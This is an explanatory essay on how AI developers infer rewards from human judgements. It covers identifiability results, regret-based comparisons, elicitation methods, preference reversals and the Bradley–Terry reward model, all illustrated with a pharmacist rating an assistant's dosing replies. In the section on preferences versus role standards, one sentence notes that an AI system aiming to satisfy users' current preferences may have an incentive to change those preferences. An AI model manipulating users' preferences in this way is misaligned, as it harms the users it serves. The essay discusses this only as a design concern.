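People who infer a reward from human judgements need to know which differences between rewards they can detect from the data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works this out for several kinds of data, assuming unlimited data and people who behave exactly as the statistical model describes. In the table, an episode is a complete course of action, and a stretch is any part of one.

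| Data | What remains unknown about the reward |
|---|---|
| The best actions in each state | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| Noisy choices of action, with better actions more likely | Shaping, and how the reward for an action is divided among its possible results |
| The exact return of every episode | Shaping with Φ = 0 at the start, and rewards for steps that never occur |
| Choices between gambles over episodes | Shaping with the same Φ in every starting state, the unit, and rewards for steps that never occur |
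| Noisy comparisons of stretches | Only rewards for impossible steps |
| Noiseless comparisons of stretches | At least the unit and rewards for impossible steps, and in some environments much more |

Noisy comparisons reveal more than noiseless ones, which show only which of two stretches of behaviour has the higher return. In the standard model of noise, people make more mistakes when the two returns are similar, so the frequency of mistakes indicates the size of the difference. Skalse and colleagues warn that this advantage depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, and real people are unlikely to follow the model perfectly.

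Many of these gaps in knowledge are harmless if the developer only wants the best policy in the environment that supplied the data, but they can be serious if the environment changes. If the pharmacist's outcome scores are the rewards, a refusal averages 60 when 10% of users then take a wrong dose. The average is also 60 if a wrong dose earns 600 and the other results earn 0, so no record of which actions people choose in this environment could distinguish the two rewards. If 30% of users guess wrongly instead, the second reward gives refusals an average of 180, well above the clear reply's 100. Skalse and colleagues prove that with data of this kind, the learned reward for an action can be almost anything in a new environment where the action's results have different probabilities.

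People can avoid this problem by comparing sequences of actions, because they see what happened as well as what the agent did. But then it matters whether they are judging the result or the decision.

### Judging results or decisions

Suppose the assistant guesses a dose with an even chance of being right, and happens to be right. Someone who judges by results would score the guess at 100 and prefer it to a refusal, while someone who judges by the quality of the decision would score it at 50, its expected score, and prefer the refusal.

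Most systems that learn rewards from comparisons assume that people compare stretches by the sum of the rewards within them, or partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people compare regret instead. The regret of a stretch is

Σ [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)],

where V\*(s) is the best expected return available from each state s, and Q\*(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a and then acts as well as possible. Refusing in the earlier example has a regret of 90 − 60 = 30. A stretch in which the agent always chooses a best action has no regret, however badly things turn out.

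Knox and colleagues imagine one car speeding towards a brick wall and another escaping a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher partial return because it has not yet hit anything, but most people would probably prefer the second, and scoring by regret also favours it.

Knox and colleagues tested the two models by asking people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to compare stretches of a delivery game on a grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50, and each move lost 1 or 2 depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Regret predicted people's preferences better than partial return did, and the rewards learned using regret led to policies that matched people's interests better.

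This is good evidence that people consider where a stretch leaves the agent, not only the points it collects. It doesn't show that they ignore luck, because no move's result in the game depended on chance. In such a game, regret depends only on the points earned and on how good the first and last positions are, so a good decision can't turn out badly. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, and that training or task design can influence which they do. If so, a developer should tell annotators which kind of judgement to make. Judging decisions also requires annotators to know what a good decision would have been, which is hard for someone who doesn't know the correct dose.

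Knox and colleagues also show that comparisons by partial return can leave out essential information. If people compare only stretches of equal length, adding the same amount to every reward changes none of their answers. But in a maze, an agent that gets a reward of −1 per step learns to reach the exit quickly, while one that gets +1 per step learns never to leave. Regret doesn't have this problem, because changing which actions are best also changes the regrets.

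The two models agree when two stretches start in the same state, have deterministic results and run to the end of the task. They can therefore agree about complete replies to one question and still disagree about parts of a long conversation. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but developers fit their answers as partial returns. The fitted reward for an action is then the action's negative regret, which is what shaping produces on average if Φ = V\*. In principle, this reward leaves the best actions unchanged in the same environment, but it may change them in another, because V\* depends on what is likely to happen next.

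### Writing a duty into the outcome

Some people judge acts partly by duties, such as the duty to keep a promise. Suppose the assistant promises a user not to tell his sister about his medicine, and she later asks about it. Telling her might do some good. If the score counts only the effects on the user and his sister, and those effects would be the same without the promise, then the promise doesn't change the score.

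A defender of value functions can reply that breaking a promise is part of the outcome, so "the sister knows" and "the sister knows because the assistant broke its promise" are different outcomes. The second could score 30 points lower. Philosophers call this consequentialising. It usually allows scores to reproduce the verdicts, but it has several drawbacks.

The state must record the promise, because the sister's question looks the same whether or not the promise was made. Recording one promise is easy, but a full account of duty might also have to include past favours, apologies and what the user agreed to. In the general case described by Bowling and colleagues, the reward depends on the entire history.

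The scores also depend on whose broken promises they count. If the value function subtracts 30 points for every broken promise, the assistant should break one promise to stop two other people from breaking theirs. Someone who believes in a duty to keep her own promises would usually reject this. The function could count only the assistant's promises, but then two agents with the same moral views would need different value functions, and neither function would measure only how good the outcome is. Even then, the assistant would break one promise today to avoid breaking two tomorrow, unless the function also gave special weight to the assistant's present actions.

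A large enough benefit can outweigh any finite penalty. If breaking a promise subtracts 30 points, a benefit of 31 points would justify breaking it. A designer who wants a firmer rule could limit the probability that the assistant breaks its promise, but Bowling and colleagues show that such limits can violate the expected-utility axioms. Suppose the limit is 10%, and keeping the promise brings a benefit of 50 while breaking it brings 100. The designer prefers keeping the promise to breaking it for certain, because breaking it for certain exceeds the limit. But she prefers a 10% chance of breaking it, which is within the limit and has an average benefit of 55, to keeping it for certain. Together, these preferences violate the independence axiom. An absolute ban violates the continuity axiom instead, because any chance of a broken promise, however small, is worse than none.

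The most serious problem may be that the scores no longer explain anything. If we can count any feature of an act as part of its outcome, the claim that the right act has the highest score rules out very little. We first decide that breaking the promise is wrong and then choose a penalty that gives this answer. Such a score can still be useful for training an assistant, but it is not independent evidence that the assistant should keep its promises.

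### Reward as a notation

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) objects to treating the reward hypothesis as obvious. A designer who writes down a Markov reward accepts all five axioms, perhaps without noticing. Completeness rules out goals that involve incomparable values, such as happiness and justice on some views, and independence rules out some attitudes to risk, including the Allais pattern. The paper recommends that researchers who use rewards understand what the axioms exclude and consider other ways of describing goals, but it does not ask them to abandon rewards.

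The objection about incomparability applies to any single score, whether or not it is a sum. The objection about risk is more specific to rewards, because a person may care how much the total varies. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 with equal probability and can then add 0 or 1. Always adding 1 gives an average total of 1.5, but the total varies. Adding 1 only after a 0 always gives exactly 1, and someone who strongly dislikes variation would prefer this. For that person, the best second step depends on the first result, which a Markov reward cannot reflect unless the state records it.

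Abel and Ho argue that rewards get their meaning from preferences. If so, rewards are a notation for preferences, and shaping changes the numbers but not which policies are best. Other notations include rules in formal logic, limits on several quantities, and programs that produce rewards. Some can express preferences that Markov rewards cannot, but they may be harder to compute with. Two notations with the same meaning can also differ in how useful they are. For example, "cook at home more" is easier to plan around than "eat out less".

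The comparison with language is inexact because the preferences a reward expresses depend on the environment. The two rewards for refusing to state a dose express the same preferences when users guess wrongly 10% of the time, but very different ones when users guess wrongly 30% of the time. A developer who wants a reward to express the same preferences in a new setting therefore has to check it against people's judgements there.

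## Asking people how good things are

Developers check scores against human judgements by asking people questions, and the answers depend on the question. The table shows five common kinds of question and the usual way to turn each answer into a score.

| Question | Typical wording | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | "How good is this reply, from 0 (worst possible) to 100 (best possible)?" | The answer itself |
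| Magnitude estimate | "If a refusal is 10 points bad, how many points bad is a wrong dose?" | The answer divided by 10, with a refusal as the unit |
| Best and worst | "Which of these replies is best, and which is worst?" | Times chosen as best minus times chosen as worst |
| Time trade-off | "How many years in full health would be as good as ten years with this illness?" | The answer divided by 10 |
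| Ratio comparison | "How many times as valuable as the second paper is the first?" | The ratio to a reference item, multiplied along a chain of comparisons if necessary |

### What each question assumes

A rating takes a few seconds. It is accurate if the pharmacist and the people who use her answer agree on what the lowest and highest scores mean, and if equal steps between those scores stand for equal differences in quality, which most people manage only roughly. The end points are easy to overlook. For example, a pharmacist who has seen only harmless replies may give a useless one 0, which leaves no lower score for a reply that recommends a wrong dose.

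A magnitude estimate has no upper limit, so the rater can call a wrong dose five times or five thousand times as bad as a refusal. But there must be a point where badness is zero (here, reply A), and her numbers must be proportional to how bad she thinks the replies are.

Picking the best and worst of a small set is easier, but the resulting scores may not show how much better one item is than another. Suppose a pharmacist prefers reply A to B, B to C, and C to D, and sees every possible set of three. She picks A as best three times and B once, and picks D as worst three times and C once. Subtracting each reply's worst picks from its best picks gives scores of 3, 1, −1 and −3. The scores would be the same whether she thought D was slightly worse than C or a thousand times worse. We can learn about distances from these scores only if she sometimes changes her mind, and does so more often when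 two replies are close in quality.

Health economists use the time trade-off to score illnesses. If someone considers ten years with an illness as good as six in full health, the illness scores 0.6, on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1. This assumes that, at any given level of health, the value of a life is proportional to its length. In Smith and Dyer's example, a person values a life at its level of health times the square root of its length. For her, ten years at a health of 0.6 are worth 0.6 × √10, or about 1.90, the same as 3.6 years in full health. The method would therefore score the illness 0.36 instead of 0.6. The standard gamble avoids the assumption about time, but its scores depend on her attitude to risk.

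### Testing ratios

Nuño Sempere's *Simple comparison polling to create utility functions* presents a web tool in which users say how many times as valuable one item is as another, using their own definition of "valuable". In one example, a user rates Claude Shannon's paper *The Mathematical Theory of Communication* as about 50 times as valuable as the book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Sempere takes this to mean that the user would be indifferent between the paper and 50 books as valuable as that one. This gives the ratio a clear meaning but assumes that the fiftieth book would add as much value as the first.

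We can check ratios against each other. Suppose a pharmacist says that a wrong dose is 5 times as bad as a refusal, and that a refusal is 4 times as bad as a clumsy reply. A wrong dose should then be 5 × 4 = 20 times as bad as a clumsy reply. If she says 10 when asked directly, no scores can fit all three answers. She originally rated the clear reply 100, the clumsy reply 90, the refusal 60 and the wrong dose 0, so the last three are 10, 40 and 100 points below the clear reply. Those ratings match her answers of 4 and 10, but they make a wrong dose only 2.5 times as bad as a refusal, instead of 5.

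Passing this test doesn't prove that the ratios are right. Someone who always reports the square of the ratio she has in mind would answer 25, 16 and 400 when she means 5, 4 and 20. Her answers would still pass, because 25 × 16 = 400.

Sempere gives an example that fails the test. A user judged one document to be about 50 times as valuable as a second, and a third to be about 100 times as valuable as the first. The third should then be about 5,000 times as valuable as the second, but the user put it at about 1,000 times. An earlier run with the same documents gave fairly different ratios, which were more consistent with each other. This is too little data to show how common such errors are, but it suggests that users should repeat the exercise.

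The tool can reveal inconsistent ratios but not circular rankings, because its sorting method skips any comparison whose answer already follows from the ranking so far. If a user prefers A to B and B to C, the tool won't have her compare C with A.

### Choosing one bet and pricing another higher

If several questions measure the same values, people's answers to them should rank two options the same way. *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) found that people's choices between two bets often imply a different ranking from the prices they put on them. The study paired a safer bet with a riskier one of similar average value. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the riskier bet had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. These bets are worth $3.95 and $3.94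 on average.

In the first experiment, 173 male students chose the bet they preferred from each pair, without playing for money. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time and gave the lowest price at which they would sell each one. In 42.5% of cases, they chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. They did the opposite in only 3.1% of cases. They had rated how strongly they preferred the bets they chose. These ratings were just as high when their prices contradicted their choices, so indifference does not explain the result.

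In Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation, people price a bet by starting with the amount they could win and then adjusting downwards, usually by too little, but they have no such starting point when they choose between two bets. A second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supports this. Differences in the amount to win affected only the students' prices, and differences in the amount to lose affected only their choices. This time, the students stated the most they would pay for a bet. These prices were lower than in the first experiment, and the two kinds of reversal were closer in frequency, at 27.1% and 12.7%.

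The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that careless answers or poor incentives caused the preference reversals. They openly designed the experiments in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics. In one experiment, some students received a flat fee and others played for real money. When students chose the safer bet, they priced the riskier one higher 56% of the time with the flat fee and 70% of the time with real money.

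Lichtenstein and Slovic also found that gamblers in a Las Vegas casino used different strategies for choosing and pricing (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, 1972). Reversals are not inevitable. *The preference reversal phenomenon* (Grether and Cox, 1996) studied the effects of markets, incentives, repetition and feedback, and Collins and James (2015) credit this work with making reversals less common.

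Another reported effect of question wording has held up less well. The psychologist Eldar Shafir reported that an option with both striking advantages and striking drawbacks does better when people are asked which option to choose than when they are asked which to reject. A preregistered replication with 1,026 people found similar effects in two of his eight problems, opposite effects in two, and no effect in the other four.

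### Answers that barely change with quantity

The prices people say they would pay can also be insensitive to how much of something is on offer. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much their households would pay to stop migratory birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. They told one group that the measure would save 2,000 birds a year, a second group 20,000, and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Per bird, that is 4 cents in the first group and less than a twentieth of a cent in the third.

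A common explanation is that people picture a single bird covered in oil and pay according to how the picture makes them feel. But the survey described even the largest number as about 2% of the bird population, so some respondents may reasonably have thought all three numbers were small. Each person also saw only one number, so they had nothing to compare it with.

However, the economist Richard Carson reviewed surveys of this kind in 1997 and found that larger quantities attracted higher offers in most of them. This is reassuring, but a value function also has to get the size of the increase right. If people offer $80 for 2,000 birds and $100 for 200,000, the order is sensible, but an analyst still has to decide whether they really value the extra 198,000 birds at only $20.

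### Values reported with error, or constructed on the spot

These results could mean that people have stable values and report them with error, in which case we can find the values by asking often enough and averaging. They could also mean that people construct at least part of an answer when they hear the question, so a different question can produce a different value. Averaging would then only tell us more precisely how people respond to one particular question.

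Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a simple version of the error theory. Suppose a share p of the students truly prefer the safer bet, and all students make random mistakes at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. Let a be the share of answers that favour the safer bet both times and d the share that favour the riskier bet both times. Let b be the share that choose the safer bet but price the riskier one higher, and c the share that do the opposite. The two error rates then cancel out, leaving

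p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / [(a + d) − (b + c)].

With the first experiment's figures of 8.5%, 45.9%, 42.5% and 3.1%, the right-hand side is about 0.29. But p(1 − p) is at most 0.25, so random mistakes of this kind cannot explain the data.

Lopsided reversals are not enough to show that people lack stable values, because the reversals could instead come from people being less certain about some bets than others. *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (Loomes and Pogrebna, 2017) describes people who are on average indifferent between two bets and a certain sum of money, but whose choices vary more when the riskier bet is involved. If they are offered a slightly larger sum, they might choose the riskier bet over it 27% of the time and the safer bet over it only 7% of the time. When choosing between the two bets, they pick each one half the time. The chance that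 they prefer the riskier bet to the money, the money to the safer bet, and the safer bet to the riskier one is then 0.27 × 0.93 × 0.5, or about 12.6%. The chance of the opposite cycle is 0.73 × 0.07 × 0.5, or about 2.6%.

A better test compares choices with other choices before comparing them with prices. Loomes and Pogrebna asked 101 people to choose between a 70% chance of £15 and a 30% chance of £40. Participants also chose between each bet and nine guaranteed amounts, from £4 to £12. They made each of these choices four times, with other questions in between. The number of times a person chose a bet over the guaranteed amounts gave an estimate of the bet's value to that person.

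Participants chose the safer bet over the riskier one about 83% of the time. The values inferred from their choices between each bet and guaranteed amounts of money ranked the bets the same way, with medians of a little over £9 for the safer bet and £7 for the riskier one. Only 10 of the 101 participants had a clear reversal in either direction. But when Loomes and Pogrebna asked the same people to state prices directly, using a standard method that rewards honest answers, they showed the usual strong pattern of reversals.

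Answers were fairly regular within each kind of task but differed between the two kinds, which is strong evidence against simple random error. More repetition would probably not make them agree. *Attentional shifts and preference reversals*, an eye-tracking study, also reports direct evidence that attention plays a role in reversals. Still, people might have stable values that show in their choices but get distorted when they state prices.

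One way to look for constructed values is to change something that should not matter. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec found that people whose social security numbers ended in higher digits offered to pay more for various goods, but nearly everyone offered more for the better of two similar goods. This suggests people may have quite stable rankings but construct the amounts. For value functions, that would make the order of the scores more reliable than the differences between them.

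### Telling values from mistakes

It is tempting to say that the choices in Loomes and Pogrebna's experiment show what people value, and that their prices are mistaken. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone cannot support such a conclusion. They describe a person as a combination of a reward, which represents what she values, and a planner, which turns the reward into actions. The planner includes all her biases and errors. An observer sees only the actions, and several combinations can produce the same ones. For example, a pharmacist who always gives reply A could fit any of these descriptions:

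| What she values | How she decides |
|---|---|
| Correct, clear replies | She picks the reply she values most |
| Wrong, unclear replies | She picks the reply she values least |
| Nothing | She gives reply A out of habit |

Any reward is compatible with a person's behaviour if we choose the right planner. Watching her in new environments may not help, because we can choose the planner for each reward to match whatever she does there. An assistant that guesses her reward could also do great harm, because whatever policy it follows, some possible reward would make its loss at least half the worst loss any policy could cause.

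When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a reward and a planner. By this measure, the second description in the table is about as simple as the first, because it only reverses what she values and how she decides. The third is simpler than a realistic account of a person, which would have to specify how strong each bias is in each situation.

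The results depend on using a reasonable programming language, because a contrived one could make any chosen description short. The claim that a realistic account is more complex is a conjecture supported by informal arguments, but the problem of reversed values does not depend on that claim.

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest adding "normative assumptions" about which values are likely and what counts as a mistake. People often agree about each other's mistakes, so they must already share some of these assumptions. For example, most people would probably accept that a social security number shouldn't affect the price of a bottle of wine. But when Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked about the Allais problem, people disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

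A natural response is to ask people which of their answers they stand by. Lichtenstein and Slovic did this in a third experiment, in which 14 students received their actual winnings. They interviewed 11 who had shown the usual reversal and urged them to change their answers. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so after learning how an experimenter could use their answers to take money from them repeatedly. Two insisted that their original answers showed how they really felt. These interviews are some evidence of which answers people endorse, but the interviewers pressed harder when students resisted. We also have to interpret what people say about their own mistakes, as we do the rest of their behaviour.

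Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and mental effort, which is called resource rationality. This would explain why someone who prices a bet starts with the largest prize and makes a rough adjustment, since a full calculation takes more effort. It also makes it unlikely that the pharmacist is carefully choosing the replies she values least. The assumption seems plausible, and it gives more weight to decisions that people have thought about for longer. However, it is itself a normative assumption, so this response to Armstrong and Mindermann accepts their main point. The assumption may also leave several reasonable interpretations of the same answers.

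### Preferences or the standards of a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that preferences are the wrong target for AI systems. They think people construct preferences from values and reasons, such as a concern for honesty or health. A ranking omits those reasons, so it may not show what a person would want in a new situation. Preferences change as people learn or adapt to bad circumstances, so an AI system that aims to satisfy a user's current preferences may have an incentive to change them.

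They propose instead to align a system with standards suited to its role. For a general-purpose assistant, this means acting as a good assistant would. Such an assistant admits uncertainty about what a user wants, respects the user's values, and helps with a difficult choice without pretending to know the best option. It also considers other people's interests. Under this standard, if a user hopes to hear that a double dose is safe, the assistant should still tell him the correct dose.

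Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that many developers already use something close to this approach. When annotators compare two replies, they usually judge whether a reply is helpful, harmless or true, rather than reporting which they would like to receive. The researchers call these judgements "goodness-of-a-kind" judgements. They accept that a single reward can work in narrow contexts where people are willing to trade values off against each other, such as buying groceries, but doubt that it will generalise well to other contexts.

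The best answer to this proposal is that people still have to judge how to apply a standard, so changing the target doesn't remove the problems of measurement. Suppose a good medical assistant should be both cautious and useful. Someone must then decide whether a clumsy answer is better than a refusal, and by how much. If a developer asks annotators for ratings in some cases and choices in others, the annotators' judgements of what a good assistant would do could conflict, just as prices and choices do.

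The standards of a role can also be wrong. In the early 1960s, most American doctors thought it best not to tell patients they had cancer, although surveys suggested that most people would want to know. Those preferences were a good reason to change the standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could reply that they want everyone with a stake in a role to help set its standards, which would give preferences some influence.

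Even so, the proposal improves the question. "Which reply would a good medical assistant give?" is clearer than "Which reply do you prefer?", because annotators then know to set aside their own tastes. Developers can test whether they are able to.

### Getting scores from inconsistent answers

Developers often need scores even when people's answers are inconsistent. For ratios, one solution is to spread the disagreement evenly. Sempere's example ratios of 50, 100 and 1,000 are inconsistent by a factor of 5, because the third should be the product of the first two, which is 5,000. If we divide the first two by the cube root of 5 (about 1.71) and multiply the third by it, we get about 29, 58 and 1,710, which are consistent apart from rounding. But this treats all three answers as equally reliable, and if the user was more confident about one of them, it should move less.

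To turn simple comparisons into scores, we can train a small neural network to score the outcomes, adjusting it so that the preferred option in each comparison tends to get the higher score. In principle, we could instead rank every outcome and then use standard gambles to score those between the best and the worst. But sorting 1,000 outcomes takes roughly 8,500 comparisons, and an ordinary sorting method is less forgiving, since it may not recover from a single mistake.

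In a toy experiment with simulated choices, a network of this kind learned to rank a list of items correctly. The gaps between its scores were roughly equal, although consistent comparisons contain no information about the gaps. When 10% of the choices were random, the network still recovered the order. When some of the preferences were circular, it gave the items in the circle similar scores and put the others in roughly the right order.

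The judge might have been inconsistent because she found the items almost equally good, in which case similar scores make sense. Or she might have had a clear preference in every pair and followed a rule that produces circles, like the students in Tversky's experiment who ignored small differences in the chance of winning. The network would give similar scores in both cases, so reading them as near-indifference requires an assumption about which of her answers were mistakes. The comparisons alone cannot confirm that assumption.

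## Fitting scores to comparisons

A hurried pharmacist who can't look anything up may contradict herself when she compares the same two replies more than once, and she will do so more often for some pairs than for others. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone used such inconsistency to measure how far apart items are on a scale. Developers of AI systems now train reward models on almost the same principle.

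### Distances from inconsistency

Thurstone considered a judge who compares samples of handwriting. A sample's apparent quality varies from one occasion to the next, and he assumed that it follows a normal curve around a typical value. The judge picks whichever sample seems better at the time. If the typical values of two samples are far apart, their curves barely overlap and she nearly always picks the same one, but if the values are close, her choice often changes.

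The typical value is the sample's score. For two samples with scores V₁ and V₂,

V₁ − V₂ = z · √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂),

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of their apparent quality, and r is the correlation between the two when she judges them together. The number z comes from a table of the normal curve. It is 0 if she prefers the first sample half the time, and 1 if she prefers it 84% of the time. In the simplest version, every sample varies equally and independently, so the distance between two samples is z times a constant.

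Thurstone defined the scale's spacing so that one judge's impressions follow a normal curve. He thought data could still show this definition to be a bad one, because distances calculated from different comparisons have to agree, and he expected them to agree for only one shape of curve. When many judges each compare a pair once, the normal curve is instead an assumption about how the judges differ, which he considered safe unless prejudices split the group.

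The method works even when there is nothing physical to measure. For *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, published the same year, Thurstone listed 19 offences, including vagrancy, forgery and kidnapping, and had people judge all 171 pairs.

### The Bradley–Terry model

In 1952, the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model that uses a slightly different curve, the logistic:

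P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V(A) − V(B))).

The log-odds of choosing A, ln[P / (1 − P)], therefore equal the difference between the two scores. A function that turns a difference of scores into a probability of choice is called a link function. We can write this one as σ, so that P(A over B) = σ(V(A) − V(B)).

Suppose the hurried pharmacist compares three pairs of replies many times each:

| Pair | How often she picks the first | Odds | Log-odds, or gap |
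|---|---|---|---|
| A (clear) over B (clumsy) | 73% | 2.7 | 1 |
| B (clumsy) over C (refusal) | 88% | 7.3 | 2 |
| C (refusal) over D (wrong dose) | 88% | 7.3 | 2 |

If D scores 0, then C scores 2, B scores 4 and A scores 5. We can always choose three gaps to match three percentages, so the fit doesn't test the model yet. But the model also predicts the result of a comparison she hasn't made. A scores 3 more than C, so she should prefer A to C about 95% of the time.

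With more data than gaps, an analyst chooses the scores that make the observed choices most probable. The logarithm of that probability, the log-likelihood, is

Σ log σ(V(winner) − V(loser)),

where the sum runs over all the comparisons. If A wins 73 of 100 comparisons with B and the gap is g, their part of the sum is 73 log σ(g) + 27 log σ(−g). Its slope is 73 − 100σ(g), which is zero when σ(g) = 0.73, so the best gap is the one that predicts the observed share.

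This is logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes from a weighted sum of predictors. Each option has its own predictor, which is 1 when the option is first in a comparison, −1 when it is second and 0 when it is not in the comparison. The fitted weights are the options' scores.

A reward model replaces the list of scores with a neural network, usually a language model with a final layer that produces one number. The network reads a prompt x and a reply y and computes a score r(x, y). For each comparison, training reduces the loss

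−log σ(r(x, preferred reply) − r(x, other reply)).

Each training step pushes the preferred reply's score up and the other's down. The push is proportional to the probability the network gave the other reply, so it is 19 times as strong when that probability was 0.95 as when it was 0.05. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes this as the most common way to train a reward model. The method is convenient because annotators never have to state a number.

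If we rescale the pharmacist's comparison scores to run from 0 to 1, C is at 0.4 and B is at 0.8. Her standard gambles gave 0.6 and 0.9. The gamble scores describe what risk she would accept to get a better reply, while the comparison scores describe how reliably she picks one reply over another. C's comparison score of 0.4 means that the model predicts the log-odds of her choosing C over D to be 0.4 times the log-odds of her choosing A over D.

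The difference matters when someone averages the scores. Suppose an assistant has an even chance of giving reply A or reply D if it answers. Answering then averages 0.5 on both sets of scores. Refusing scores lower than that on the comparison scores (0.4) but higher on the gamble scores (0.6). A developer who trains the assistant to maximise the average comparison score therefore trains it to take a gamble that the pharmacist would turn down.

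### What the comparisons determine

Only differences between scores affect the predicted choices, so analysts have to choose the zero point. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026), for example, makes the scores add up to zero.

The unit depends on how consistent the judge is. If the pharmacist took more care and all her log-odds doubled, she would prefer A to B 88% of the time and C to D 98% of the time. The scores would be 0, 4, 8 and 10, although the replies would be no better or worse. The relative spacing of the scores would be the same, so this is harmless within one set of judgements. But a larger gap in one dataset than in another may only mean that the first dataset's judges were more careful.

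Annotators usually compare replies to the same prompt, so a developer could add 50 to the score of every reply to a question about medicine without changing any predicted choice. A reply about medicine that scores 4 therefore isn't necessarily better than a poem that scores 3. The scores can still be used to choose among replies to one prompt, or between two assistants that answer the same prompts, because every option would gain the same amount.

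Comparisons must also link the options, directly or through other options. If the pharmacist compared A only with B, and C only with D, we would know the gap within each pair but not how far apart the pairs are. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) states that, for linked options, scores that reproduce every percentage exist if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every loop of comparisons. Those scores are unique apart from the choice of zero. If the pharmacist preferred A to C only 80% of the time, the log-odds from A to B to C and back to A would be 1 + 2 − 1.4 = 1.6, so no scores would fit exactly and the method would produce a compromise.

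If A beats B every time, the data don't determine the gap between their scores, because a larger gap always makes the data more probable. This is the normal situation for AI systems. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) points out that large preference datasets typically contain each comparison only once, so the winner of each pair has won every time. A reward model still arrives at finite gaps because it gives similar replies similar scores. If clear replies beat clumsy ones in 73% of a thousand different pairs, and the network can detect nothing else about them, it will learn a gap of about 1. That gap describes this type of pair and may be wrong for any particular pair.

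All these distances depend on the link function. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry model by assuming that the difference between two replies' scores follows a logistic distribution. Thurstone's normal distribution gives nearly the same spacing for the pharmacist's replies, with C at 0.40 and B at 0.79. It predicts that she will prefer A to C 96% of the time instead of 95%, and telling those predictions apart with reasonable confidence would take about 1,600 comparisons of A with C. The two distributions disagree much more about rare events. She would choose the wrong dose over the clear reply about once in 150 comparisons under the logistic distribution and about once in 660 under the normal.

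### Frequency and importance

The main objection to these scores is that how often people choose an option shows how easily they can tell it is better, which may have little to do with how much better it is. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares two pairs of replies. In the first pair, the replies differ only by an obvious spelling error. In the second pair, one reply contains accurate health information and the other contains dangerous medical advice. People would choose the better reply nearly 100% of the time in both pairs, so the Bradley–Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally large.

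Thurstone (1927) recognised part of this problem in *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, which imagines three samples of handwriting, X, Y and Z. The standard deviation of judges' opinions is one and a half times as large for Y as for X, and one and a half times as large for Z as for Y. If Y is one of X's standard deviations above X, and Z is one of Y's standard deviations above Y, then judges prefer Y to X and Z to Y equally often, 71% of the time, even though the distance from Y to Z is one and a half times the distance from X to Y.

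His full equation can partly correct for this because it gives each option its own standard deviation. It also explains the spelling example. Two replies that differ by one letter will seem good or bad together, so r is close to 1 and the square root is close to 0. Suppose both replies have a standard deviation of 1 and their scores differ by 0.3. The judge will choose the correctly spelled reply 98% of the time if r is 0.99, but only 58% of the time if r is 0. The Bradley–Terry model has no correlation term, so fitting it to the 98% would produce a large gap between the scores.

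An analyst could detect this mistake by comparing both replies with a third. If the correctly spelled reply beats the third 70% of the time and the misspelled reply beats it 69% of the time, the spelling error lowers the score by only about 0.05 on the Bradley–Terry scale, not the 3.9 that the direct comparison implies. But this check requires repeated comparisons of the same replies, which developers rarely collect.

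Even if the model were exactly right, it could not measure very large gaps in practice. Suppose clumsy wording lowers a reply's score by 1 and dangerous advice lowers it by 100. Under the model, a judge would choose the dangerous reply over one with neither flaw less than once in 10⁴³ comparisons. But real judges sometimes misread replies or click the wrong button. If they do so once in a thousand comparisons, no fitted gap will be much larger than 7, however bad the worse reply is.

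Whitfill and Slocum proved that when comparisons show only which reply is better, no training method that uses them can be guaranteed to find the model a developer would most prefer. Suppose one model gives the better reply to a prompt about a medicine, and another gives the better-worded reply to a prompt about a film. One developer cares more about the medicine and another cares more about the film, but they agree about which reply is better for each prompt. Their comparisons are therefore identical, so any method will choose the same model for both developers, and one of them will get the model they like less.

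The proof is simple and seems right, but it doesn't show how often training methods go wrong in practice. It also applies only to comparisons of replies to the same prompt. A developer could instead ask which matters more, the improvement on the medicine question or the one on the film question. This is still a choice between two things, and the earlier results on judged differences and on gambles show that enough such choices can determine the distances between scores. The theorem is therefore a good argument for comparing across prompts, but a weaker one for asking people to state amounts.

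### Asking what an improvement is worth

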